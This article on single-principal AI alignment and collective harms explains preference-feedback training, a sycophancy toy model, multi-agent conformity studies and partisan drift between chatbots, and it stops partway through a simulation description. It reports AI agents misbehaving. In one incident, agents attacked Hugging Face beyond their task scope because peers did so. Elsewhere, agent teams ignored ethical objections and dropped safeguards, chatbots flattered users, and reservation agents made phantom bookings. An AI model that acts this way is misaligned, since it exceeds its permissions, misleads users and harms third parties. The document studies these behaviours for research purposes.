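# Single-principal alignment and collective harms such as polarisation and homogenisation

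## What does it mean to align an AI system with one principal?

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Developers can rarely write down in full what makes an answer helpful or a decision fair, so they train systems on examples, ratings and written guidance. The resulting behaviour may differ from what they intended.

Most alignment methods fit a system to a single source of goals, which may be one user, the company that operates the system, or a group of paid raters whose judgements the developer merges into one score. Some harms appear only across many users and many systems. Political groups may become more polarised, or students and researchers may produce more similar work, even though each user was content with the replies they received. Whether these methods can detect such harms, let alone prevent them, depends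 largely on what the training optimises and for whom.

### Principals and agents

In economics, a principal is a party that delegates a task to another party, the agent, as an employer does to an employee or shareholders do to a manager. In AI alignment, the agent is the AI system, and the principal is the person or body it acts for and whose goals it should serve. A single-principal alignment method fits a model to one source of goals.

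Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish between identifying a goal, conveying it and carrying it out. Alignment between a principal and an AI system can fail at any of these steps. The principal may be wrong about what she wants. She may know what she wants but fail to convey it. In one of their examples, a man tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., hoping to reach his brother, and wakes his boss. Or the system may receive the right goal and still act on it badly.

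The comparison with employment is limited because an AI system starts with no desires of its own. An employee has them, and economists study how pay and contracts can align them with the employer's. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute misalignment in AI entirely to missing information, since designers could program the correct goal if they could state it in full.

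That leaves open whose goal it is. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, counts users, designers, companies and even the people a system affects as possible principals, and points out that a model can be well aligned relative to one and misaligned relative to another. A claim that a system is "aligned" is therefore incomplete unless it names the principal.

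### How training on preference feedback works

The best-known single-principal method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. Post-training today also includes instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer questions in a consistent format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers use RLHF for qualities that a program can't easily check, especially style and subtler human preferences.

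An early and well-documented case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as raters. The contractors first wrote sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine of the model's own replies, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Judgements about which of two or more replies is better are called preference feedback.

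In the next step the developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a number, r, as the reply's score. To link scores to choices, they usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If a rater preferred A but the model scores A two points below B, the formula gives that choice a probability of only 12%, so fitting raises A's score and lowers B's.

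Finally, the developers tune the language model itself. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard version, tuning maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

where KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when both models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as they come apart. The constant β sets the price of that drift. The penalty has two purposes. The reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it learned from, so the tuned model should not wander far from them. The penalty also helps to preserve some variety, because without it the model could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

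The method works by its own standard. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and raters who had supplied no training data favoured it at about the same rate. But the standard is narrow, because the reward depends only on one prompt and one reply. It doesn't account for the replies other people received or what readers did with them. Ouyang and colleagues met a small version of this problem when they asked contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the outputs.

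Several later methods change parts of this procedure. Direct preference optimisation, for example, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each reward function corresponds to a best-tuned model, so developers can train the language model directly on the recorded choices, using its own probabilities as an implicit reward. The objective and the source of the goals stay the same.

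Training on written principles replaces much of the work people do comparing replies. Developers write a rubric, or "constitution", and a language model applies it to pairs of replies to produce the preference data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the problem of combining people's judgements reappears when someone has to choose the principles and settle conflicts between them.

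In the original assistance game, a theoretical model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. This gives the robot a reason to learn about the human's goal and the human a reason to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) starts with the same two players. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to many humans with different goals, who may then have a reason to mislead the robot about what they want.

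### One user, one operator, or many raters

"Single principal" can mean quite different things in practice, and the differences matter for collective harm.

In the most literal case, the principal is one user. Personalisation fits a model's replies to that user, for example by drawing on earlier conversations. This respects differences between people, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that individual reward models are expensive to train and store, and that one policy for everybody may be better where a shared notion of truth or safety matters more than personal taste. Ouyang and colleagues considered a compromise, with separate models for groups with different values, but conceded that such models might still affect the wider society.

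The principal may also be an operator, the company or person that creates, runs and controls the system. Operators and users often want the same thing, but their aims can differ. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business that builds on a language model and might want its customers to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which the customers may not want.

In the usual RLHF arrangement, many raters supply the judgements and the developer fits one reward function to all of them. Formally, this still has a single principal, even though dozens or thousands of people take part, as a small calculation shows.

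Suppose that 100 raters compare replies A and B to a political question. Seventy always prefer A and thirty always prefer B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to this result gives A a score 0.85 points higher than B's. If one undecided rater instead judges the pair 100 times and picks A seventy times, the fitted gap is also 0.85 points, so the reward model represents disagreement between people in the same way as one person's indecision.

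Tuning can then enlarge the gap. In the ideal solution to the tuning problem, the odds of A against B equal their starting odds multiplied by exp(0.85/β). If the starting model gave both replies equally often and β is 1, the tuned model gives A seven times for every three times it gives B, which matches the split among the raters. If β is 0.1, it gives A about 4,800 times for every B, so the reply the thirty dissenters preferred almost never appears, although nobody decided to exclude it.

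Halpern and colleagues describe the assumption behind this step, that raters are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a common truth. When several raters judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority verdict. Shirali and colleagues call the assumption that raters are interchangeable the preference homogeneity assumption, and prove that it fails for mixed populations. Even if each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a single such formula cannot in general reproduce the group's choices. The trained model may therefore reflect a set of preferences that no actual rater holds.

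How much this assumption matters depends on the task, and it may do little harm for summaries and everyday instructions. In the InstructGPT project, raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group almost as well as those of raters inside it (69.6% against 72.4% accuracy). This is decent evidence that the models had not merely memorised a few people's tastes, but weak evidence about the wider public, because the raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, recruited through two vendors. To save money, most comparisons were labelled by just one contractor each, so researchers could seldom tell from the data which questions divided people.

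The raters shared their influence with OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the rating instructions and ruled on borderline cases, and with the company's customers, who supplied most of the prompts. A reward function fitted to "human preferences" therefore reflected the company's views as well as those of its contractors, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. Under direct alignment, an AI system pursues the goals of its principal, the operator, whatever the effect on others. Under social alignment, it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects.

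In their main example, a man called Mark develops a recommender, a program that selects what each person sees on a social network, with the goal of maximising engagement. He finds out that it has led to a sharp rise in political polarisation but does not change course. Direct alignment holds because the recommender does what its operator wants, but social alignment fails because the recommender harms the rest of society and its goal did not account for that harm.

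In a companion example, Mark builds the same recommender but is dismayed when he learns about the polarisation. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of direct alignment, because Mark cared about more than engagement but gave his system too narrow a goal. The program and its effect on the public are the same in both examples, which differ only in the owner's attitude.

Better single-principal methods for eliciting goals would help in the example where Mark is dismayed by polarisation. He could state his concern and have the system act on it, provided that he can measure the effect. These methods would not help the public in the example where the owner is indifferent, because a system that fit his goals more exactly would only pursue engagement more closely. Korinek and Balwit grant that a perfectly altruistic owner would close the gap between direct and social alignment, but they add that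 an altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a kind of dictator.

Social alignment is demanding, but it allows for some people to lose. When one company improves its AI system and takes customers from a rival, most societies accept the rival's loss as fair competition. Korinek and Balwit therefore limit social alignment to choices that people broadly agree on, and leave the rest to politics and law. Polarisation is a harder case than their example because many people dislike it in general, but may disagree about how much is too much or which side should move.

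### Externalities and collective effects

The harm that Mark's recommender causes is what economists call an externality, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the choice that caused it. Externalities can be local. If an AI system that screens job applicants unfairly rejects one of them, the harm falls on that applicant, and an auditor could find it in a single file.

A collective effect is a property of a population of users and systems that cannot be detected in any single interaction. For example, showing that essays are becoming more alike requires comparing many essays. Collective effects often include externalities, since polarisation also affects many people who never used the system. Externalities raise the question of whose interests count, but collective effects are also hard to observe, because somebody has to gather data from many people to detect them.

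Polarisation has two main forms. The first, ideological polarisation, is growing distance between groups in opinion. A simple way to measure it is to ask members of two parties to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 10 for an issue, then subtract one party's average from the other's. If the averages move from 4 and 6 to 3 and 7 over several years, the distance has doubled from 2 to 4. This distance can grow because people changed their minds or because people switched parties without changing their opinions, and a chatbot could hardly be blamed for both in the same way.

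Affective polarisation is growing dislike between groups. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate their own party and the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A person who gives her own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45, and researchers average this gap across respondents. Affective and ideological polarisation can change separately. For example, voters may come to detest each other while their views on taxation stay the same. Finding no change in opinions therefore doesn't rule out a change in hostility.

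Homogenisation is a loss of variety, either across the outputs of models or in people's work and views. To measure it in texts, researchers commonly use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then average the similarity across all pairs of texts. An average near 1 means that the texts are nearly interchangeable. Because essays on the same question always resemble each other to some degree, researchers need to compare the average with a baseline, such as the average for essays on that question by people who had no AI assistance.

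Polarisation and homogenisation can increase together in one population, although they sound like opposites. If the supporters of two parties get their arguments from different chatbots, their texts may become more similar within each party and less similar between the parties. The average similarity across all pairs of texts could then stay flat and hide both changes, so similarity has to be measured separately within and between parties.

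## How can AI systems that each serve their own user harm everyone together?

An AI system can give each user the reply that user prefers and still leave all of them worse off. Preference feedback records what a principal, or a rater standing in for one, thinks of a reply. But some of the reply's harms fall on other people, or appear only when many similar replies add up. Training on this feedback makes a model produce more of the kinds of replies that principals or raters prefer, so the training doesn't account for those harms unless somebody finds another way to include them.

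The argument does not show that harm will occur, because a reply that users like may also benefit strangers. Good advice on treating an infection, for example, can protect the user's neighbours. Training on user feedback leaves out such benefits as well as harms to others. The result is harmful overall only if the replies users prefer harm other people more than they benefit the users. We would have to measure how often this is true of chatbots, but an example with assumed numbers shows what happens when it is.

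### A loss that no user's feedback contains

Suppose that 1,000 people discuss politics with a chatbot. It can reply candidly, or it can sacrifice accuracy to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. A candid reply has a value of 0, while an agreeing reply is worth 2 to the user, who enjoys it. The agreeing reply also makes the user a little surer of their mistakes, which they repeat to others and act on when they vote. This does 0.003 of harm to each of the other 999 users.

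Whatever the others do, each user gains 2 by choosing the agreeing reply. But if all 1,000 choose it, each also loses 0.003 for each of the other 999, or 2.997 in total, and ends at −0.997. If nobody chose it, each would be at 0. The decline is easy to miss while it is happening, because even when 667 people have chosen the agreeing reply, each of them is still just above 0. The other 333 are each at about −2.

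Preference feedback would not reveal the loss even once everyone gets agreeing replies. If the developer then asked one user to compare an agreeing reply with a candid one, he would lose 2.997 through other people's replies in either case. He would be at −0.997 with the agreeing reply and at −2.997 with the candid one, so he would prefer the agreeing reply by 2 points, as he did before the harm began. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so the shared loss cancels out. If the fitted scores match these values, the formula predicts that users will pick the agreeing reply 88% of the time, whether everyone is at 0 or at −1. More feedback of this kind would only make the estimate of the 2-point difference more precise.

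The result depends on the size of the harm. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.003, universal agreement would leave each user better off, at about +1. The break-even point is about 0.002, far too small for anyone to notice in a conversation.

In this example the harms simply add up, because the users' chatbots do not respond to one another. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) imagines a case where the systems do respond. Three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to guarantee their own users a table. The restaurants' systems react by overbooking, and pricing systems adjust to demand that isn't there. Every system meets its objective, but hundreds of people cannot dine even though "fully booked" restaurants have empty tables.

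Trivedi and colleagues trace such failures to an assumption developers make when training AI systems. In the standard mathematical model, an agent in state s takes action a, and the probability of the next state s′, written P(s′ | s, a), stays the same whatever strategy the agent adopts. After release, other people and systems observe the strategy, π, and adapt to it, so the probabilities become P_π(s′ | s, a), which depend on π. Phantom bookings look effective in records of how restaurants used to behave, but they stop working once restaurants overbook. The San Francisco story is invented, but Trivedi and colleagues also point to a real case, in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than a competitive price without communicating explicitly, benefiting sellers at buyers' expense.

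### Does alignment carry over from parts to wholes?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that even if an individual AI system satisfied an agreed specification, this would not make society safe, because alignment "does not compose". If aligning each model is supposed to justify releasing it, it must stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned models. If researchers need a separate standard for groups of models, then aligning each model does not guarantee that the group is aligned. A standard for groups would not be enough either, because groups of AI systems also have to deal with people, institutions and changing incentives.

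Part of his case concerns the world into which developers release a system. He cites work by Ensign and colleagues on predictive policing, in which a program sends more police to an area, the police observe more crime there, and the program uses those observations to send even more police. This feedback loop can run out of control even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Small changes can also push people across a threshold. In another of his examples, hackers would normally give up on a target built on unfamiliar software, but an AI system explains the software's architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each answer is permissible by itself, but together they may make the attack feasible.

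Großmann's claim is about guarantees, so a single counterexample would establish it. It would not show how often aligned systems combine badly, or how badly. The best evidence he cites on those questions comes from experiments with groups of AI agents.

### Agents that follow the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 50 agents, all running on the same language model. Each agent held one of two opposing opinions. At every step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and did not see its own earlier answer. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, on subjects ranging from immigration to cats and dogs.

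One formula fitted the behaviour of almost all the models on almost all the pairs:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion. The balance of opinion, m, is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. h is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

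Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If only 5 of the 50 agents hold it, m is −0.8 and the probability drops to 6%. The group can then stay for a very long time on the side its members lean against. According to the theory, which De Marzo and colleagues borrowed from the physics of magnets, this can happen at β = 2 only if h is smaller than about 0.27. A stronger leaning always pulls the group back. If β is 1 or less, no group gets stuck.

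Google's Gemma 3 27B showed both patterns. On "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split consistently settled on self-identification. But when 45 of the 50 agents started on biological sex classification, almost every run ended there. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, the groups always returned to renewables, however few supporters they started with. Groups running on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender question either. Across all the pairs, De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups could get stuck on more than 60% with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with the Gemini model they tested and about 30% with GPT-5-mini. They tested the theory on 20 random pairs per model by starting groups on the side they would not normally settle on. It correctly predicted on which pairs the groups would stay there and on which they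 would return.

In this study, "misaligned" means that a group ends on the opposite side from the one it would reach from an even start. The definition doesn't refer to anyone's goals, and a group of agents that ends up favouring dogs harms nobody. The agents had no task, no user and no arguments to weigh, only a list of other agents' positions. The experiment therefore doesn't show harm to people, but it does show that a developer who tests a model from a neutral start may fail to predict what many copies of it will do once they see one another's answers.

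A recent incident suggests that agents with real tasks can behave in a similar way. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Großmann quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope but added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". However, METR classed the episode as misalignment, so it is hardly an example of well-aligned agents causing harm together.

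### Teams of agents that serve one client

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, address harm more directly. They worked mainly with Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published constitution, and compared a single agent with an "AI organisation", a team of agents with different roles and a common goal. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which United States agencies had penalised companies. One client is a regional bank that wants to grow its profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had done this through discriminatory lending.

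The other two tasks required software. One team had to build a news recommender that maximised views, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. Another had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers could measure harm directly in these tasks, as the share of recommended articles that were misinformation and the share of sepsis cases missed. They had a language model judge the proposals, using one rubric for business value and another, adapted from the constitution, for ethics.

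With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the organisations' proposals did better than those of single agents on business goals but scored an average of 2.92 points lower on the seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that engaged with the request. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found those from organisations less ethical, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's averages were further apart, at 0.42 and 0.85, so its scores may have exaggerated a real difference.

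The transcripts suggest two causes, division of labour and poor coordination. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered its ethics, whereas an agent assigned only the financial projections or the web search usually did not. In the news task, most single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while the teams almost always left such safeguards out. Coordination failed when some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and later dropped them from the correspondence. Agents who reviewed one another's code also tended to run the existing tests and approve it. The researchers sampled 90 different organisations, and the gap between single agents and teams did not depend strongly on how the team was arranged.

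Opus 4.5, a better model than its predecessor Opus 4.1, closed most of the gap in ethics scores between organisations and single agents in some tasks, but not in all. The table gives the average score of organisations minus that of single agents for each model, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
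| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the teams lost most of their business advantage along with their ethical disadvantage. Shen and colleagues found no general gap between single agents and teams in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in teams, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the instructions for working in a team.

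Each of these teams served a single client, so the experiment does not reproduce the situation of many users each having their own assistant. It is still relevant because the client received a more effective proposal that would have harmed borrowers, patients or readers. The harm arose from how the agents divided the work, so a developer who had tested only the single agent would have missed it.

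Großmann also cites an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, in which agents with a shared goal began to pursue conflicting ones once they could talk privately, and work by Bajaj and colleagues, in which the order in which agents spoke changed the group's decision. He cautions that these studies define alignment differently and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start. A defender of single-principal methods can therefore argue that the failures occurred because the agents were not aligned well enough, and the improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 gives this argument some support. The news recommender is evidence against it, because a better-behaved model did not change the gap there.

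### Could well-aligned assistants prevent the harm?

The toy example assumed that users care only about themselves, but many people also care about others. The agreeing reply is worth 2 to the user, and the other 999 lose a total of 2.997. If she gave their losses slightly more than two-thirds of the weight she gives her own, the reply would no longer be worth it to her, and an assistant that served her well would be candid. This limits the argument, because serving one principal need not mean ignoring everyone else. But she would have to know about a loss of 0.003 per person, and she couldn't learn that from feedback on single replies. If most of the other users cared less than she did, her restraint would also do little to improve her own position.

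Assistants might help people reach an agreement instead. Everyone in the example would gain from a rule that gave all of them candid replies, because each would move from about −1 to 0. Negotiation among 1,000 people normally takes too much effort to attempt, but AI systems that know their users' interests could make it much easier. Each user would still gain 2 by becoming the only exception to the rule, though, and an assistant devoted to him alone would have reason to look for one. So the agreement would need some way to detect and deter exceptions. Trivedi and colleagues make the related, more general point that several stable arrangements may be possible, some much better than others, and that people and their AI systems won't necessarily end up in a better one.

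Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from harm alone, since an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. He recommends judging a system against a target fixed in advance, much as a court judges negligence by what a person could have known at the time. Critics therefore cannot conclude from a polarised public that chatbots failed their users. Defenders also cannot wait until harm appears and then declare that the systems were never truly aligned, because that would make "aligned systems do no collective harm" true by definition.

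Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, similarly separates the two problems. He lists systemic harms that may arise as people delegate more economic activity to AI, including changes in labour practices and social norms, but distinguishes them from the question he addresses, whether AI agents can reliably, safely and ethically pursue the goals set for them. Ensuring that agents can do this could still leave the systemic harms in place.

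### Critch and Christiano on competition

In 2021 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano debated whether aligning each system with its principal would prevent human extinction, the most extreme collective harm. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagined companies that adopt AI software to manage their staff and make more profitable decisions. Companies that hold back fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, faster than regulators can follow. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. Eventually, production uses up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

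Critch then changed the details of the story. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of falling out of use. Every version ends the same way because competition drives it. He called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example was a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there whoever is in front, even if one person wanders off for a while. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had contributed to the idea, explained that in such cases the structure of a market, including its monopolies, unions and regulation, accounts for the outcome better than the conduct of any one firm. Critch thought work on individual systems was valuable, but that people would also have to reduce competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies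 to deal with one another.

Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that the systems in the story were already misaligned. He saw no reason why an AI system that really worked for a company's shareholders would keep expanding production until they starved. He argued that an aligned company could compete just as hard and then spend the proceeds as its owners wished, and that its system would warn them of the danger. He considered it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants.

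Christiano also doubted that looking after people would be much of a competitive disadvantage. He estimated that if the average investor saves 99% of income and one investor saves only 95%, that investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, the loss is nearer a third, which makes his case slightly stronger.

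Critch answered that the boards themselves would loosen their control. Regular meetings with the AI system slow a company down, so the board tells the system to proceed without meetings, perhaps against the system's own advice. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none is willing to be the only one that does. He treated alignment as a matter of degree. Each board lets it slip a little to keep up, and he expected the resulting small advantages to accumulate before regulators stepped in. Christiano accepted that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. But he expected aligned AI systems to face much the same coordination problems as people do, and considered alignment with a single principal the most promising area for further work. Critch thought an additional researcher would achieve more by working on bargaining and cooperation.

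Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about what "misalignment" means, since the boards in Critch's scenario approve each step of a drift that Christiano would call misalignment. Their more substantial dispute was over how much of a disadvantage it is to keep serving people while rivals do not. Critch thought the disadvantage could be decisive, and Christiano thought it was tiny.

Christiano's reply is more persuasive about extinction than about polarisation or homogenisation. If an honest adviser told shareholders that they were about to lose their food and water, they would have a strong reason to act, and so would governments. An equally honest chatbot could tell its user only that each reply agreeing with him harms every stranger by 0.003, and that he would lose 2 if he alone gave it up.

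## Do AI models drift apart when different publics train them?

The example of 1,000 users treated them as a single public, but people choose between rival chatbots. Suppose Democrats mostly rate one model's replies and Republicans mostly rate another's. If each developer trains on feedback from its own users, the models may drift apart even though neither developer wants to take a side.

The Manhattan Institute had already warned that people might seek out AI systems that reinforce their beliefs. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* that these users could also change the systems they choose. They describe a self-reinforcing "centrifugal alignment spiral" that requires three conditions. First, people's politics must influence which model they choose. Second, feedback from a model's users must change the model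 lastingly, including on questions they didn't rate. Third, users must notice the resulting differences and choose accordingly, so that the audiences separate further. Any of these conditions could fail. For instance, people may care more about price than politics, or a developer may balance the feedback before training on it.

### Do people choose chatbots by party?

The main evidence on which models people choose comes from a companion experiment by Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, which Törnberg and colleagues summarise. 1,884 participants in the United States evaluated answers from four AI systems, then chose a system to use in a task that paid for accurate answers. Some participants saw brand names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, the chatbot from xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties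 was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the paid task. Paying for accuracy therefore didn't remove the influence of politics, perhaps because people expected the model they found congenial to be more accurate.

Participants also returned to a model they had previously preferred 71% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen among the four at random. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates from the experiment imply repeat rates of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names, so brand loyalty can explain only part of these repeat choices. Some participants may have stayed with the model they thought was best.

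Another experiment, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), let people choose between left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checking bots. 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. But 75.4% of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot, so a political match was probably not the only reason people chose it.

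It is less clear how far the wider public has split between models by party. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT, 8% Grok and 6% Claude, so the two models that divided participants by party have fairly small audiences. EMI Research Solutions' *Who knows generative AI*, a market-research survey, found that 19% of people in each party were familiar with Claude, and that 18% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats were familiar with Grok. But familiarity is a poor guide to use. Anchorchange's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* describes a survey of campaign professionals in which Claude's users were mainly Democrats, ChatGPT's leaned Republican and almost all of Grok's were Republicans.

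### Training copies of one model on opposite feedback

To test whether audiences can change a model, Törnberg and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two copies each of three openly available models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. One copy of each model learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse.

The researchers built synthetic audiences from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that records how members of each party answered. For each of 500 training questions, the original model wrote eight answers, each selecting one of the listed options. A program then drew 50 synthetic users from the audience. Each user preferred the answer whose option had the most support among real members of that user's party and rejected the answer whose option had the least. The researchers then trained both copies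 on these choices using direct preference optimisation.

This procedure exaggerates agreement within each party. If real Democrats split 60 to 40 between two options, every synthetic Democrat prefers the more popular one. The 90/10 audiences are also deliberately lopsided. Törnberg and colleagues describe the design as a stress test of whether the effect can occur at all, not an estimate of how far real audiences have sorted themselves.

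Both copies of each model answered 160 questions not used in training, again chosen for large differences between the parties. The prompts contained nothing about the user's politics. The table shows how often the two copies picked different answers. The figures for stronger training are averages over five complete runs.

| Model | Stronger training | Weaker training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
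| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | not tested |

The weaker training made one pass through the data instead of two and used a third of the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Copies trained this way with the same audiences disagreed on only five or six of the 160 questions. How far models diverge therefore depends heavily on how intensively a developer trains them on the feedback, and companies disclose little about this.

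Two copies of a model can choose different answers without differing politically, so the researchers also measured the political direction of each answer. They scored it as the share of Democrats who supported it minus the share of Republicans who did. For example, if the copy with the Democratic audience picks an option that 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support, it scores +0.30. If the other copy picks one that 35% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support, it scores −0.25, and the gap on that question is 0.55. Averaged over all questions, the gap had the expected sign in every run for all three models. If the feedback had no political effect, five such runs in a row would occur about 3% of the time.

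The average gap was small, however. The values Törnberg and colleagues used to calibrate their later simulation imply that it was about 0.02 to 0.045 under the stronger training. Many of the differences between copies must have cancelled out or had little to do with party. Some may have arisen by chance, and the main experiment had no pairs of copies trained on the same mix of feedback to check this. The consistent direction is therefore better evidence than the headline figure of 40.9%.

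In a stricter test, the copies were trained without a whole subject, such as economic policy and welfare, and then asked only about that subject. Qwen's copies still gave different answers on 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% with differently worded instructions. They kept about two-thirds of their political gap under one wording and more than four-fifths under the other. Mistral's copies showed a stable political gap mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies often disagreed, but the direction of their disagreement changed with the subject and the wording. Some of these tests were very small, with only eight questions on foreign policy. The results suggest that feedback on one issue can affect answers on others, but not that the models acquired a coherent ideology.

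### More feedback and pooled feedback

Törnberg and colleagues tested the effect of accumulating feedback on a still smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. When they raised the number of synthetic users per question from 10 to 20 to 50, disagreement between the copies rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%. The questions and the balance of the audiences stayed the same, and nobody's views became more extreme.

They then tried pooling, which means training on feedback from all groups together. With 20 users per question, they replaced a growing share of each copy's own audience with users from the whole survey population.

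| Share of feedback from the whole population | Copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The average political gap also fell, from 0.057 to 0.009, although it rose slightly at the final step. The researchers ran each condition only once, but the accumulation and pooling tests both included a run with 20 users per question and no pooling. The copies disagreed on 26.9% of questions in one and 31.9% in the other. That five-point difference gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. It makes the rise from 10 to 50 users less certain, but the drop to 3.8% is much too large to attribute easily to chance.

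Pooling is simple when one developer controls both models. Rival companies would have to share data or agree on a common reference set, and someone would have to decide whose preferences the pool should represent.

### How a small difference could grow

A single round of training cannot show a spiral, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated 100 rounds. Their simulation has 5,000 users and four AI models, each with a position on a political scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half of the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, and their views never change. The models start close to the centre, with small random differences. Each round has three steps.

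1. Every user picks a model. The probability of picking a model at position z is proportional to exp(−α|x − z|), where x is the user's position and α measures how much political distance matters to users.
2. Every user gives feedback equal to their own position plus some random noise.
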